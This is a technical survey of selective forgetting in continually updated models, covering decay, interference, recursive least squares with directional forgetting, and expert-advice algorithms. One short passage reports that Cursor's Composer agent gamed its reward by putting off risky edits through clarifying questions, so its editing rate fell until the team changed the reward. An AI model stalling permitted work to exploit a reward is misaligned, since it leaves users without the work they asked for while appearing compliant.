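# Selective forgetting in online learning: how continually updated models can drop outdated mappings and keep what is stable or rare but important

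## Why continually updated models forget, and why one retention horizon is not enough

In online learning, a model updates after each new example or small batch and usually cannot revisit past data. Recommender systems, spam filters and demand forecasts often work this way because the relations they have to learn keep changing, as when viewers tire of a topic or spammers change their wording. Continual learning is the wider study of models that train on a changing sequence of data or tasks. Models in both fields have to forget some of what they learned to stop giving outdated answers, but if they forget too easily, they lose information that is still true. Selective forgetting is the attempt to identify outdated content by a rule and remove it faster than content that is still valid.

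Most continually updated models store what they have learned in weights, the adjustable numbers that turn an input into an output. In the simplest case, a linear model, the input is a list of numbers x, the weights are a list w of the same length, and the prediction is w·x, the sum of the products of matching entries. When the true answer arrives, the learner computes the error δ (the true answer minus the prediction) and adds α·δ·x to the weights. This change, called a gradient update, moves the weights in the direction that reduces the squared error on that example fastest, and the step size α scales the change. Neural networks make the same kind of update across many layers of weights.

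Researchers call the ability to learn new things plasticity and the ability to keep old ones stability. Raising α increases plasticity but reduces stability, and lowering it does the opposite. This is the stability-plasticity trade-off, which almost everything written on the subject mentions.

### Decay and interference

Learned content fades from a model in two ways, and they call for different remedies.

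Decay removes a fixed fraction λ, the decay rate, of a stored quantity at each update, whether or not anything has contradicted it. If nothing refreshes the quantity for T updates, (1−λ)^T of it remains. With λ = 0.01, 37 percent is left after 100 updates and about 0.004 percent after 1,000. The retention horizon, roughly how many updates past information keeps influencing the model, is about 1/λ, or 100 updates here.

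Interference can cause forgetting without any such rule. Suppose a linear model has learned the right answer for an input x1 and now takes a gradient update on another input x2, with error δ. The weights move by α·δ·x2, so the prediction on x1 moves by α·δ·(x2·x1), where x2·x1 is the overlap between the inputs, even though the right answer for x1 has not changed. For example, x1 = (1, 1, 0) and x2 = (0, 1, 1) share their middle feature, so their overlap is 1. With α = 0.1 and δ = 2, a single update shifts the prediction on x1 by 0.2. If the model keeps training on x2 until its error there vanishes, the total shift is δ·(x2·x1)/(x2·x2), where δ is the initial error, which here gives 1.0. This total does not depend on α, so a smaller step size delays the damage but does not prevent it.

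The shift can also be useful. If both inputs follow the same rule, learning about x2 improves the answer on x1, an effect known as backward transfer. Models can generalise only because inputs share weights. A lookup table with a separate entry for every input avoids interference, but it has no answer for an input it hasn't seen.

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed in 1989 how badly new training can interfere with what a neural network has already learned. They trained a small network on 17 addition problems involving the number one (1+1 through 9+1, and 1+2 through 1+9) until it answered all of them correctly, then trained it on 17 problems involving two. After one round of training on the twos, the network no longer answered the ones correctly. Even 1+2 and 2+1, which appeared in both sets, got worse at first. In a second experiment, they copied a study of human memory in which people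 learn a list of pairs and then another list with the same cues and new partners. After the same amount of practice on the new list, people still got half of the old list right, while the network got almost none. McCloskey and Cohen tried more hidden units, other learning rates, extra training on the old list and frozen weights, but none of these helped enough. The network could learn both lists when they were mixed together, so the order of training caused the loss, not a lack of capacity. Researchers call such severe loss catastrophic forgetting.

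How much a new task erases depends on the stream of data as well as on overlap. *Formalizing Forgetting* (Cao, Cheng and Shen, 2026) derives upper bounds on forgetting for a learner that meets a sequence of tasks, each in a single pass over n examples, with no replay. The clearest case is a strongly convex loss, which is bowl-shaped with curvature of at least μ everywhere. Over one pass, apart from noise, the bound on the squared distance between the weights and the new task's best weights shrinks by a factor of (1−γμ)^n, where γ is the step size. This has the same form as the decay formula, with γμ in place of λ. Under these conditions, the influence of the starting weights shrinks geometrically over a long run of new data, even though the learner has no explicit decay rule.

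More data per task shrinks the part of the upper bound that comes from gaps between tasks, until that part depends only on how far each earlier task's best weights are from the last task's. More data also increases the part that comes from noise, which grows in proportion to n. Spacing similar tasks apart lowers the bound when each task has plenty of data, while grouping them lowers it when each task has little. Because these results are upper bounds, they don't capture an effect found in earlier experiments, where moderately similar tasks interfered with each other most.

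Cao and colleagues measure forgetting as the growth in distance from an old task's best weights. This is a problem for studying selective forgetting because the measure rises just as much when a learner drops an outdated mapping as when it loses one that still holds. Much of the continual-learning literature has the same problem, since its benchmarks usually treat every earlier task as still worth knowing.

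Long training can also cause loss of plasticity, a decline in a network's ability to learn new things. For example, some units may end up giving the same output for every input, and new data then barely change the weights feeding into them. Such a network may still retain what it learned earlier, so a test of retention alone would miss the problem.

### Three kinds of content

A warehouse robot that keeps learning while it works might learn which shelf holds which product. After a restocking, part of that knowledge becomes a stale mapping, a learned link from inputs to outputs that was once right and no longer is. The robot also learns how its wheels respond to the motors. This is part of its stable dynamics, the learned structure that stays true while particular mappings change. Finally, it learns to stop when a person steps into a dark aisle, which happens perhaps twice a year. This is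 a rare safety-relevant state, meaning knowledge, behaviour or an instruction that a system seldom needs but that prevents serious harm when it does.

The robot should forget the old shelf map within hours. It should average its wheel model over months of data, since every extra observation improves the model. It must retain the stopping behaviour through long periods when no data refresh it, and losing that behaviour would not lower the robot's daily performance figures.

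Age is a poor guide to what a model should forget. An old shelf location and the behaviour of stopping for a person in the aisle may both have gone three months without confirmation. New data contradict the shelf location when the robot goes to look, but the robot has no new data about people in the aisle. A rule that treats missing data as evidence that a mapping is outdated will delete the stopping behaviour, which the robot still needs.

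Regularisation adds a penalty or constraint that limits how far an update can move a model from what it has learned. Elastic weight consolidation, for example, penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. Replay keeps a buffer of past examples and mixes them into later training, so that old and new data shape the weights together, much as in McCloskey and Cohen's mixed lists. Both methods preserve outdated mappings as well as they preserve valid ones, unless something identifies which are outdated.

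### A tracker with two speeds

The drawback of a shared horizon appears even in a very simple learner, a tracker that estimates a single quantity drifting as a random walk. At each step, the quantity changes by a random amount with mean zero and variance q. The tracker observes it with noise of variance 1 and moves its estimate a fraction α of the way towards each observation. Each update keeps a fraction 1−α of the old estimate, so here the decay rate λ equals α and the retention horizon is about 1/α.

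Let V be the average squared gap between the estimate and the quantity. In one step the old gap shrinks to (1−α) of its size, a share α of the new observation noise enters, and the quantity drifts again. These contributions are independent, so

V_new = (1−α)²·V + α² + q.

In the long run V settles down, and solving for it gives the steady error:

V = (α² + q) / (α(2−α)).

The α² term comes from noise and dominates when the horizon is short, while the q term comes from drift and dominates when the horizon is long. For example, a quantity that drifts quickly might have q = 0.01, and one that drifts slowly might have q = 0.000001.

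| Step size α | Retention horizon | Error, fast quantity | Error, slow quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 updates | 0.105 | 0.053 |
| 0.01 | 100 updates | 0.51 | 0.0051 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 updates | 5.0 | 0.0010 |

The tracker follows the fast quantity best with α near 0.1 and the slow one best with α near 0.001. Using 0.1 for both makes the slow quantity's error about 53 times larger than at its best α, and using 0.001 for both makes the fast quantity's error about 48 times larger. A compromise of 0.01 makes each error about five times larger. The fast quantity's error is then nearly all lag, because the tracker still relies on outdated observations, while the slow quantity's error is nearly all noise, because the tracker has discarded observations that were still useful.

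For small α, a step size k times too large or too small multiplies the error by about (k + 1/k)/2. Being off by a factor of two therefore raises the error by 25 percent, and being off by a factor of ten makes it about five times as large. This tolerance is the best argument for a single horizon. The ideal step size grows with the square root of the drift variance q, so if two quantities have drift variances that differ by a factor of 16, their ideal step sizes differ by a factor of four. The geometric mean of those step sizes is off by only a factor of two for each quantity. Many engineers would accept 25 percent more error in exchange for having one setting to tune. A single horizon becomes hard to defend when speeds of change differ by orders of magnitude, as they do between a shelf map and the behaviour of a wheel.

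Rare content makes the problem much worse, because no single value of λ comes close to working for it and for both the fast and slow quantities. Suppose the same system also stores a response to a situation that comes up once in 10,000 updates, and shrinks that response by the shared fraction λ at every update. At λ = 0.001, which is ideal for the slow quantity, less than 0.005 percent of the response is left when the situation comes up. Keeping half of it would require a λ of about 0.00007. At that setting, the fast quantity's error rises to about 72, nearly 700 times its best value, and the slow quantity's error is seven times its best value. The exact threshold for the response to survive depends on how strongly each encounter restores it.

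### Forgetting as lost predictive information

The tracker discards old observations by design, and at the best α this is the correct behavior. It is awkward to call both this and the collapse of the addition network "forgetting". *Forgetting Is Everywhere* (Sanati, Lee and colleagues, 2025) defines the term in a way that separates the two.

This measure of forgetting starts from a learner's predictive distribution, the probabilities it assigns to what it will observe from now on. The learner generates its own next k observations by sampling from those probabilities, then trains on them with its usual update rule. This is repeated many times from the same starting state, and the resulting predictive distributions are averaged. The average should match the original distribution, because the sampled data contain no information the learner did not already have. Any difference counts as lost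 predictive information, and its size, on a standard measure of distance between probability distributions, is the learner's propensity to forget.

A learner that applies Bayes' rule exactly passes this test with a score of zero, and Sanati and colleagues prove that it does so even when its model of the world is wrong. For example, someone who starts with no view about a coin's bias and sees two heads and one tail should give the next toss a 3/5 chance of heads. An imagined head would raise that to 4/6, and an imagined tail, which has probability 2/5, would lower it to 3/6. The average of these two results, weighted by their probabilities, is 3/5 again. Ordinary gradient descent lacks this property, and so does variational inference, a common approximation to Bayes' rule that takes less computation. In a small demonstration with four data points, both gave different answers when the same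 points arrived in a different order.

The theorem does not imply that a model with a low propensity to forget is current. A Bayesian learner that expects drift discounts old observations, as the tracker does. The tracker with the best α is the long-run form of the Kalman filter, the exact Bayesian method for this problem. By the new definition it forgets nothing, because its estimate already contains everything the old observations can still contribute to a forecast. But a Bayesian learner that wrongly expects the quantity to stay fixed also scores zero, and it keeps averaging in stale data forever. The only other zero-scoring rule that Sanati and colleagues identify is to ignore new data altogether. Exact Bayesian updating is infeasible for large neural networks, so those that are continually updated do forget in practice.

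Some of that forgetting may be useful. On a regression task, Sanati and colleagues varied a network's size and its optimiser's momentum (how much of the previous step carries over into the next), then compared the average propensity to forget with how quickly the training loss fell. Networks with a moderate propensity to forget learned fastest, while too little forgetting went with slow adaptation and too much with unstable training. In further tests with other architectures and datasets, learning speed also did not steadily rise or fall with forgetting.

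This finding concerns how fast the model learns the current data, and momentum also affects learning speed for reasons other than forgetting, so the experiments do not isolate forgetting as the cause. The measure also combines everything the model forgets into one total, so losing an outdated shelf location can count as much as losing a vital emergency response.

### Two systems in service

*Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes a recommender system from ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, that keeps training on users' clicks and likes after deployment. Most of its weights are in embedding tables, which hold a separate list of numbers for each user, video or other ID. One production model had around 1,000 of these tables. An ID expires after a set period of inactivity. Engineers can choose that period for each table, because some features depend more on history than others,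 so a single model can have many retention horizons.

The design also reduces interference. Many recommenders save memory by letting unrelated IDs share an embedding, so an update for one user changes the predictions for another. Monolith gives each ID in its tables its own embedding, and it outperformed versions with shared embeddings on a public film-ratings dataset and in production. The embeddings feed into a dense neural network that all IDs share. This network's weights change much more slowly, and ByteDance copied them to the live service once a day, compared with once a minute for the embeddings.

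More frequent updates modestly improved ad ranking on a public benchmark. Liu and colleagues trained a model on five days of advertising data, then fed it two more days in sequence. They measured AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random clicked advertisement above a random unclicked one. AUC was about 79.4 percent without online updates, 79.66 percent with updates every five hours, and 79.80 percent with updates every half hour. In a week-long live test on one of ByteDance's advertising models, the reported improvement in AUC was far larger, between 14 and 18 percent.

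IDs that appear too few times never enter the tables, on the grounds that the model has too little data to fit them and that leaving them out does not hurt its quality. This is sensible for short videos, but quality here means average ranking quality. The same reasoning would remove a warehouse robot's rarely used stopping behaviour, because losing it would barely change the average. The expiry timer also cannot distinguish a user who has left for good from one on a long holiday.

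A model can make its own training data stale, as happens with Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit in the code editor Cursor. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, explains how the company trained Tab by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards actions that earn reward. In their simplified version, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25 and no suggestion scores 0, so the model should make a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance exceeds 25 percent. The method needs reactions to the current version of the model, because reactions to an earlier version no longer give a valid estimate of how to improve the current one. The team therefore released a new version, collected fresh data and trained again, in a cycle of 1.5 to 2 hours. Each cycle replaced the data but continued from the existing weights. The resulting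 model made 21 percent fewer suggestions and had a 28 percent higher accept rate.

Cursor published that account in September 2025. SpaceX has since bought the company, as Cursor (2026) announced in August. The editor became Grok Build on November 30 (Bonifacic, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, 2026).

Tab handled over 400 million requests a day. At that volume, a situation that arises once in ten million requests occurs about 40 times a day, so the stream includes many rare cases simply because it is so large. Whether the model learns the right thing from them depends on the reward, and a hurried programmer's decision to accept a suggestion is weak evidence of whether it is harmful.

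Cursor later applied the same approach to Composer, its coding agent. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report releasing new versions as often as every five hours, each after it passed a set of regression tests. Such tests catch losses only in the abilities they cover. At one point Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because the reward did not penalise it for code it never wrote, and its rate of editing began to fall. The team noticed the fall in its monitoring and changed the reward. Composer edits code often enough for such a change to be visible, but a behaviour that a system needs only twice a year is too rare to monitor this way.

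## A tracking filter that forgets only where new data arrive

Recursive least squares (RLS) is the standard method for estimating a system's parameters as measurements arrive. It extends the previous section's tracker from one quantity to several. It also stores how much data supports each estimate, so a designer can discount old data for some parameters and keep it for others. Control engineers have worked on methods that do this since the 1980s.

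### How the filter learns and forgets

RLS assumes a linear model,

y = φθ,

where θ is a list of unknown parameters, φ is a row of known inputs called the regressor, and y is the measurement. The warehouse robot, for instance, might predict the speed of its left wheel from two commands, one to drive forward and one to turn. Then φ = (drive, turn), and the parameters θ1 and θ2 are the wheel's responses to the two commands. When the robot drives straight ahead, φ = (1, 0).

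Each measurement triggers two updates:

R_new = μR + φᵀφ

θ_new = θ + R_new⁻¹φᵀ(y − φθ)

The information matrix R is a square table of how much information the data provide about each parameter and each combination of parameters. Each new measurement adds φᵀφ, which contains every product of two entries of φ. The covariance matrix P = R⁻¹ describes the uncertainty of the estimates. The second update is an ordinary gradient update with P in place of the step size, so RLS takes large steps where it has little information and small steps where it has a lot.

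The forgetting factor μ = 1−λ is the share of old information that remains after each update. Control engineers usually write this factor as λ, but here λ is the decay rate. This μ is unrelated to the curvature μ of the previous section. With a single constant input φ = 1, R settles at 1/λ and RLS becomes the simple tracker with α = λ.

With μ = 1, old measurements keep their full weight. R grows with every informative measurement, so the steps shrink towards zero and the filter stops following changes. *Covariance-Regulated Recursive Koopman Learning for Nonlinear Systems with Uncertain Time-Varying Dynamics* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calls this vanishing gain. Engineers find μ by trial and error, typically between 0.99 and 0.9999, according to *Recursive Least Squares with Variable-Direction Forgetting* (Goel, Bruce and Bernstein, 2020). Those values give retention horizons of 100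 to 10,000 updates.

*Mathematics of Continual Learning* (2025) notes that researchers used RLS to train neural networks layer by layer decades ago and have recently revived the method as a way to reduce forgetting. The main obstacle is the size of R, which has a row and a column for every parameter. A full matrix for a million weights would have a trillion entries.

### Persistent excitation and covariance windup

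Forgetting can speed up learning even when the parameters never change. Goel and colleagues prove that in this case, if there is no noise, forgetting makes the error shrink in proportion to μ^k after k updates. In their example without forgetting (μ = 1), the error shrinks only in proportion to 1/k.

The proof requires persistent excitation, which means that the data must keep providing information about every direction, where a direction is a single parameter or a weighted combination of parameters. Formally, there must be a window length N and a positive number c such that, over any N consecutive updates, the sum of (φv)² is at least c for every direction v of length one. A robot that drives straight indefinitely violates this condition, because φ stays at (1, 0) and provides no information about turning.

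Suppose that μ = 0.99, that the measurement noise has variance 1, and that R starts with 100 units of information on each of the robot's two parameters and zeros elsewhere. The robot then drives straight for 1,000 updates:

1. Each update multiplies all stored information by 0.99 and adds one unit for the drive parameter.
2. The drive parameter's information stays at 100, since 0.99 × 100 + 1 = 100.
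3. The turn parameter's information receives nothing and falls to 100 × 0.99^1000, or 0.0043. This is about 0.00004 of its starting value.
4. The turn parameter's variance in P rises from 0.01 to about 232, roughly a 23,000-fold increase.

Engineers call this growth covariance windup. The estimate of the turn parameter does not change during the 1,000 updates, but the filter loses its record of the evidence behind that estimate, so new measurements can change it more easily.

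When the robot next makes a pure turn, φ = (0, 1), the filter replaces 99.6 percent of its old estimate with the value implied by a single noisy measurement, compared with 1 percent before the silence. A slight turn does more harm. If the robot corrects its course slightly while driving, so that φ = (1, 0.05), and noise adds 1 to the measured speed, the estimate of the turn parameter jumps by 7.3, compared with 0.0005 before the silence.

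Goel and colleagues leave sensor noise out of their tutorial to concentrate on missing data. Without noise, windup looks much milder. They prove that the prediction error goes to zero even without persistent excitation, although the parameter estimates may settle on wrong values. Windup can still cause numerical problems through rounding. In one of their simulations, RLS fits a ten-parameter model to a system whose input is three sine waves, which provide information about only six directions. With μ = 0.999, some entries of P grow so large relative to others that rounding errors make the estimates diverge.

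Windup is especially awkward in adaptive control, where a controller uses the estimates to steer the same system that supplies the data. Lazar (2026), in *Adaptive Koopman Predictive Control without Persistent Excitation via Matrix Normal Invariant Priors*, points out that good control produces data with little excitation, which can lead to parameter drift and bursting. In bursting, which Brian Anderson analysed in 1985, the estimates drift during a long quiet period until the controller becomes unstable. The system then swings widely, which supplies the missing data, and the estimates recover. Control improves, the signals become quiet again, and the cycle can repeat. Bursting can occur without a forgetting factor, but windup makes it more likely because a large P turns small errors into large parameter changes.

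### Splitting information into directions

Goel and colleagues address this with variable-direction forgetting. At each update, their method computes the eigenvectors of R, which are perpendicular directions that each hold a separate amount of information, and measures how strongly the new regressor overlaps with each one. If the overlap exceeds a threshold ε, the method multiplies the information in that direction by μ. Otherwise, it leaves that information unchanged. It then adds φᵀφ to R as usual. In the robot's straight aisle, only the drive parameter's information fades, and the turn parameter keeps its 100 units.

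When Goel and colleagues repeated the three-sine simulation with this rule, P and the estimates stayed bounded. The estimates still did not reach the true values, because four directions had no data. The theoretical support is weaker than the simulations suggest, because they prove an upper bound on P only under persistent excitation, when ordinary forgetting also keeps P bounded.

Lai and Bernstein (2024), in *SIFt-RLS*, split R differently. The name stands for subspace of information forgetting. For a single measurement, the method separates R into two parts:

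R∥ = Rφᵀ(φRφᵀ)⁻¹φR, and R⊥ = R − R∥.

It discounts only R∥, the part that the new data touch:

R_new = μR∥ + R⊥ + φᵀφ.

The split matters when new data concern a combination of parameters. Suppose the robot has 100 units of information on driving and 10 on turning, and then drives along a curve with both commands equal to 1. The measurement gives information about the sum θ1 + θ2 but not about the difference θ1 − θ2. Variable-direction forgetting discounts the information on both parameters, because the eigenvectors of R correspond to the separate parameters and φ overlaps with both. In SIFt-RLS, R⊥ is exactly the information already stored about the difference. The variance of the difference is 1/100 + 1/10 = 0.11, which corresponds to 9.1 units of information. SIFt-RLS keeps all of these units and discounts the rest.

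Liyu Cao and Howard Schwartz published the version for single measurements in 2000. Lai and Bernstein extended it to several simultaneous measurements and derived explicit bounds on P. Their method first discards any component of the regressor weaker than √ε, so it never discounts old information in directions where the new data are negligible. The information in every direction stays above ε/λ, or above its lowest starting level if that is smaller, for any data stream, with or without persistent excitation. If the regressors are also bounded, so is the stored information, and the filter never loses its ability to adapt.

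Bounds on P do not guarantee accurate estimates. For fixed parameters, bounded regressors and no noise, Lai and Bernstein prove that an initially small error stays small. Their proof that the estimates converge exponentially to the true values also requires the filtered regressors to be persistently exciting. SIFt-RLS therefore prevents missing data from destabilising the filter, but it cannot learn a parameter without data about it.

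Lai and Bernstein's numerical test does include noise. Four parameters drift over 1,200 steps. The data inform mainly the first two for 400 steps, then the other two for 400 steps, and then a single combination of the second and third. The test compares seven algorithms:

- RLS without forgetting had the largest errors on the parameters that the data covered, because it could not keep up with the drift.
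- Ordinary forgetting, variable-direction forgetting, an older directional method and a method with a fixed forgetting factor for each parameter all followed the covered parameters. Windup gave them large errors on the others.
- SIFt-RLS followed the covered parameters and barely changed its other estimates, even with μ = 0.5, a retention horizon of only two updates. The largest eigenvalue of P stayed near 1.
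- A method with separate forgetting factors performed about as well as SIFt-RLS once Lai and Bernstein told it in advance which directions the data would cover.

Variable-direction forgetting may have done poorly partly because of its settings. It and SIFt-RLS both used ε = 0.0001, but variable-direction forgetting, as Goel and colleagues define it, compares overlaps with ε itself, while SIFt-RLS compares them with √ε, or 0.01. In the first two phases, the regressor's entries for the supposedly silent parameters were random, with a standard deviation of 0.01. Nearly all of them would exceed 0.0001, so variable-direction forgetting would discount almost every direction, much as ordinary forgetting does. A fairer test would have used a threshold above the noise-to-signal ratio, as Goel and colleagues recommend.

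### Choosing when to forget

A simpler option is to keep a single forgetting factor and suspend it when new data are uninformative. *Passive Identification of Unequal Phase Grid Impedances by Phase-Domain Source Cancellation* (2026) does this to estimate the electrical properties of a power grid from naturally occurring disturbances. Its filter updates only when the regressor is informative enough, and it forgets nothing between updates. The retention horizon is therefore measured in accepted samples instead of elapsed time. This preserves old information when no informative data arrive, but not when data are plentiful in some directions and absent in others. For example, a stream of informative driving data would keep triggering updates and erode the robot's estimates for turning.

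*On sparsity and directional forgetting in adaptive control* (Ogri, Satharasi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which this kind of compromise fails. An earlier scheme slows forgetting in every direction when information about the least-informed one runs low. In the example, the data cover both parameters for one second and afterwards only their sum. Information about the difference declines to a set minimum, and forgetting then stops. This protects the difference, but information about the sum accumulates without limit, which in RLS would freeze the estimate of the sum. A single forgetting rate, even one that varies over time, cannot both protect one direction and keep another current.

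Ogri and colleagues then prove upper and lower limits on stored information under directional forgetting. Their proof assumes an initial period that covers every direction, followed by persistent excitation within a fixed set of directions and no data outside it. A working robot would rarely meet the last condition exactly.

Gu and colleagues use prediction error to decide when to forget. While the error is below a threshold, their filter stops inflating P but keeps adjusting the estimates. This is closer to testing whether content is stale, because forgetting depends on whether the model still predicts well. The test can fail when something other than stale content causes the errors, such as a model that is too simple. Lazar notes that P can still grow without limit while the error stays above the threshold.

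Gu and colleagues tested this rule, a rule that fixes the sum of P's diagonal entries, and SIFt-RLS on models of a wheeled robot and a flapping-wing aircraft. The models are linear in many functions of the machine's state. The methods kept the filters numerically stable and accurate, and allowed reliable control when the functions had fixed limits. When the functions could grow without limit, control failed in one case even though prediction error on separate data was low.

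### When an unobserved parameter changes

Directional forgetting discounts old information wherever new data arrive, whether or not the data contradict the old estimate. When they agree, little is lost because the new measurements replace the discounted information. Where no data arrive, the filter keeps all its old information, including estimates that have become wrong.

Suppose a tyre wears down during the robot's 1,000 updates of straight driving and halves the true turn parameter. Directional forgetting keeps 100 units of information supporting the old value, so the first pure turn corrects only 1 percent of the error, and correcting half of it takes 69 such measurements. Ordinary forgetting corrects 99.6 percent at the first turn, because the windup that made the filter so vulnerable to noise also lets it respond quickly to a real change.

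The appropriate uncertainty lies between these extremes and depends on how fast the parameter drifts. If it follows a random walk with variance q per step, 1,000 unobserved steps add 1,000q to the variance. Starting from 0.01, the variance of a slowly drifting parameter with q = 0.000001 would rise to only 0.011, so directional forgetting, which keeps it at 0.01, is nearly right. With q = 0.01, the variance would rise to about 10, a thousand times the directional forgetting value but still far below the 232 that ordinary forgetting gives. The unobserved steps provide no information about q, so the designer has to supply it or estimate it from earlier data.

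Lai and Bernstein's test has the same problem. Their first parameter swings between −1 and 1 every 120 steps, including during the last 800 steps, when the data barely cover it. Its true value is about 0.87 when those 800 steps begin, so an estimate frozen there would be wrong by almost 1.9 each time the parameter reached −1, while P would still indicate the old confidence. Lai and Bernstein count it as a success when uncovered estimates change little. That is a reasonable measure of protection against noise, but it does not show that the estimates are right. They suggest combining SIFt-RLS with a separate method for the uncovered directions, such as resetting their uncertainty.

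Lazar's method returns both the estimate and its uncertainty to a prior, a model that engineers fitted before deployment. After each measurement update, it applies

θ_next = θ₀ + ρ(θ − θ₀), and P_next = ρ²P + (1−ρ²)Q,

where θ₀ is the prior estimate, Q is its uncertainty and ρ is a number slightly below 1. Directions without data drift back towards θ₀ and Q. Lazar proves that P always stays between (1−ρ²)Q and Q, whatever data arrive, which rules out windup. The price is an offset, because the method keeps pulling the estimate towards the prior even if the system has changed for good.

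The table compares the three methods on the robot's turn parameter after the 1,000 straight updates. The results for the return to a prior use ρ = 0.99 and a prior variance of 1 for each parameter, and they leave out a scaling step that Lazar's version includes.

| Method | Estimate after the silence | Share of an error that one pure turn corrects | Shift from a noise error of 1 during a slight turn |
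|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forgetting | Last learned value | 99.6% | 7.3 |
| Directional forgetting | Last learned value | 1% | 0.0005 |
| Return to a prior | Almost exactly the prior value | 50% | 0.04 |

Lazar compared the method with ordinary RLS, SIFt-RLS and Gu and colleagues' error-threshold rule on three simulated systems, including a wheeled robot and a power system. The systems changed during the tests, and the data had little excitation. Lazar's method, which returns to the prior, had the lowest overall tracking error. These results support using it where the offline model remains a reasonable guide, but a permanent change far from that model would make the offset more harmful.

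Sometimes the outdated information is the initial guess that RLS starts from, which can keep biasing the estimates when later data are too sparse. Lai, Panagou and Bernstein (2025), in *Recursive Least Squares with Fading Regularization for Finite-Time Convergence without Persistent Excitation*, let the influence of this guess fade to zero. They prove that the parameter error then also goes to zero, even without persistent excitation. Lazar's method, by contrast, preserves the initial model permanently.

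If engineers include the response to a rare safety-relevant state in Lazar's prior, no period without relevant data will erase it. A response learned in service fades toward the prior during such periods. At ρ = 0.99, only 0.00004 of its departure from the prior remains after 1,000 updates without relevant data. Directional forgetting would preserve the learned response, but only in directions that everyday data do not cover. If the rare situation shares inputs with ordinary driving, interference can still change the response.

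## Choosing among predictors with a fixed window and with kept past states

Directional forgetting selects which parts of a single model to keep. A system can also keep several complete models and change how much it relies on each. The warehouse robot might have separate shelf maps for the ordinary, holiday and clearance layouts, so that it does not have to relearn a layout from the beginning when that layout returns.

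Theorists study this problem as prediction with expert advice. A learner has n predictors, called experts, and gives them weights that add up to 1. In each round, the learner combines the experts' predictions using these weights. The true outcome then reveals every expert's loss, including those with almost no weight. Regret is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of a comparison strategy chosen in hindsight. The simplest comparison is the single best expert, and a harder one to match is the best sequence of experts with at most k switches.

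The standard method is exponential weights, also called Hedge. After a round in which expert i has loss ℓ_i, it sets

w_i,new = w_i·exp(−ηℓ_i) / Σ_j w_j·exp(−ηℓ_j),

where η is a learning rate. The weights depend only on each expert's total loss so far, so the first round counts as much as the latest. Against the single best expert this works very well. With log loss (the negative logarithm of the probability the learner gave to the actual outcome) and η = 1, regret never exceeds ln n, or 10 bits for 1,024 experts, however many rounds there are. For arbitrary losses between 0 and 1, a well-chosen η keeps regret per round to the order of √(ln n / T) over T rounds.

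Hedge does much worse when the best expert changes. Suppose expert B is best for 100 rounds and expert A for the next 5,000, and the best expert's loss is always 0.5 lower than every other expert's. If B then becomes best again, Hedge takes another 4,900 rounds to give B as much weight as A.

### A window over recent rounds

An obvious remedy is to run Hedge on only the last M rounds, which sets the retention horizon to M. With M = 100, B draws level with A after 50 rounds. But as Schneider and Vodrahalli (2024) prove in *Online Learning with Bounded Recall*, this method can have constant regret per round even against a single fixed expert, however large M is. Their counterexample uses rewards instead of losses. With M = 300 it runs as follows:

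1. In rounds 1 to 300, only A earns a point per round. The learner soon puts nearly all its weight on A and earns about 300 points.
2. In rounds 301 to 500, only B earns points. The window favours A until about round 450, so the learner earns almost nothing for 150 rounds and then about 50 points.
3. In rounds 501 to 600, only A earns points. Each new point for A enters the window just as an old point for A leaves it. B therefore keeps a lead of 100, and the learner earns almost nothing.
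4. In rounds 601 to 900, neither earns anything. The window empties, and the cycle can start again.

Always choosing A would earn 400 points per 900-round cycle, while the learner earns about 350, a loss of about 1/18 of a point per round. A longer window lengthens the cycle but doesn't reduce the loss per round. The proof covers every method that almost always follows the expert with the clearly better record in the window, which includes most standard algorithms. *Adversarial Online Learning with Temporal Feedback Graphs* (2024) notes that no learning rate fixes this problem for windowed Hedge.

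A learner with the same limited memory can do much better by restarting Hedge from equal weights every M rounds. Hedge's usual guarantee then applies to each stretch, so regret per round is at most of order √(ln n / M). Schneider and Vodrahalli prove that no bounded-recall algorithm (one that uses only the last M rounds) can improve on this rate, because M rounds are too few to reliably distinguish two experts whose average rewards differ by about 1/√M.

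Restarting makes performance drop each time, even if nothing has changed. Schneider and Vodrahalli avoid this with an algorithm that runs M copies of Hedge in every round. One copy uses only the latest round, another the latest two, and so on up to M, and the learner averages their weights. This achieves the same optimal rate but takes more computation. The latest round affects all M copies and the oldest affects only one, so recent rounds count for more. Some such asymmetry is necessary, because an algorithm that applies the same rule in every round and ignores the order of events in its window must also have constant regret per round.

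In the simulations with drifting rewards, the bounded-recall methods beat the versions of Hedge that used the whole history. On the counterexample, the plain window had large regret, while the two restarting methods did better than the best fixed expert. A plain window may therefore work well on ordinary drift, but it has no worst-case guarantee. The bounded-recall methods also all keep no information about B once it has been out of favour for M rounds.

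### Fixed share

Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, took a different approach, now called fixed share. After each Hedge update, the learner takes a fraction s of the total weight and divides it equally among the experts:

w_new = (1−s)·ẇ + s/n,

where ẇ is the list of weights after the Hedge update. No expert's weight can fall below s/n. With 1,024 experts, s = 0.01 and η = 1, A can have at most 102,400 times as much weight as B. This ratio shrinks by a factor of at least e^0.5 per round once B is best again, so B overtakes A within 24 rounds.

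For log loss and s = k/(T−1), regret against the best sequence with k switches is at most

(k+1)·ln n + k·ln((T−1)/k) + k.

The first term accounts for specifying an expert for each of the k+1 segments, and the other terms account for specifying when the switches occur. The algorithm stores one weight per expert and takes constant time per expert. For losses of at most 1 per round, Herbster and Warmuth also give a version whose bound depends on the best sequence's total loss instead of the number of rounds. These bounds require losses with suitable curvature, such as log loss or squared error. For arbitrary losses between 0 and 1, the best possible worst-case regret is of order √(T·k·ln n), according to *Tracking the Best Expert Privately* (2025).

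Fixed share keeps every expert available, but it has no record of which ones used to be good. Yoav Freund asked in 2000 whether a learner could do better if the best expert always came from a small pool of m experts. Suppose there are 1,024 experts and 100 switches, but only 4 experts are ever best. Naming an expert from the full set takes 10 bits per switch, or 1,000 bits in all. Naming the four once takes 40 bits, and choosing among them takes 2 bits per switch, for a total of 240 bits. Both totals leave out the bits needed to specify when the switches happen.

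### Mixing past posteriors

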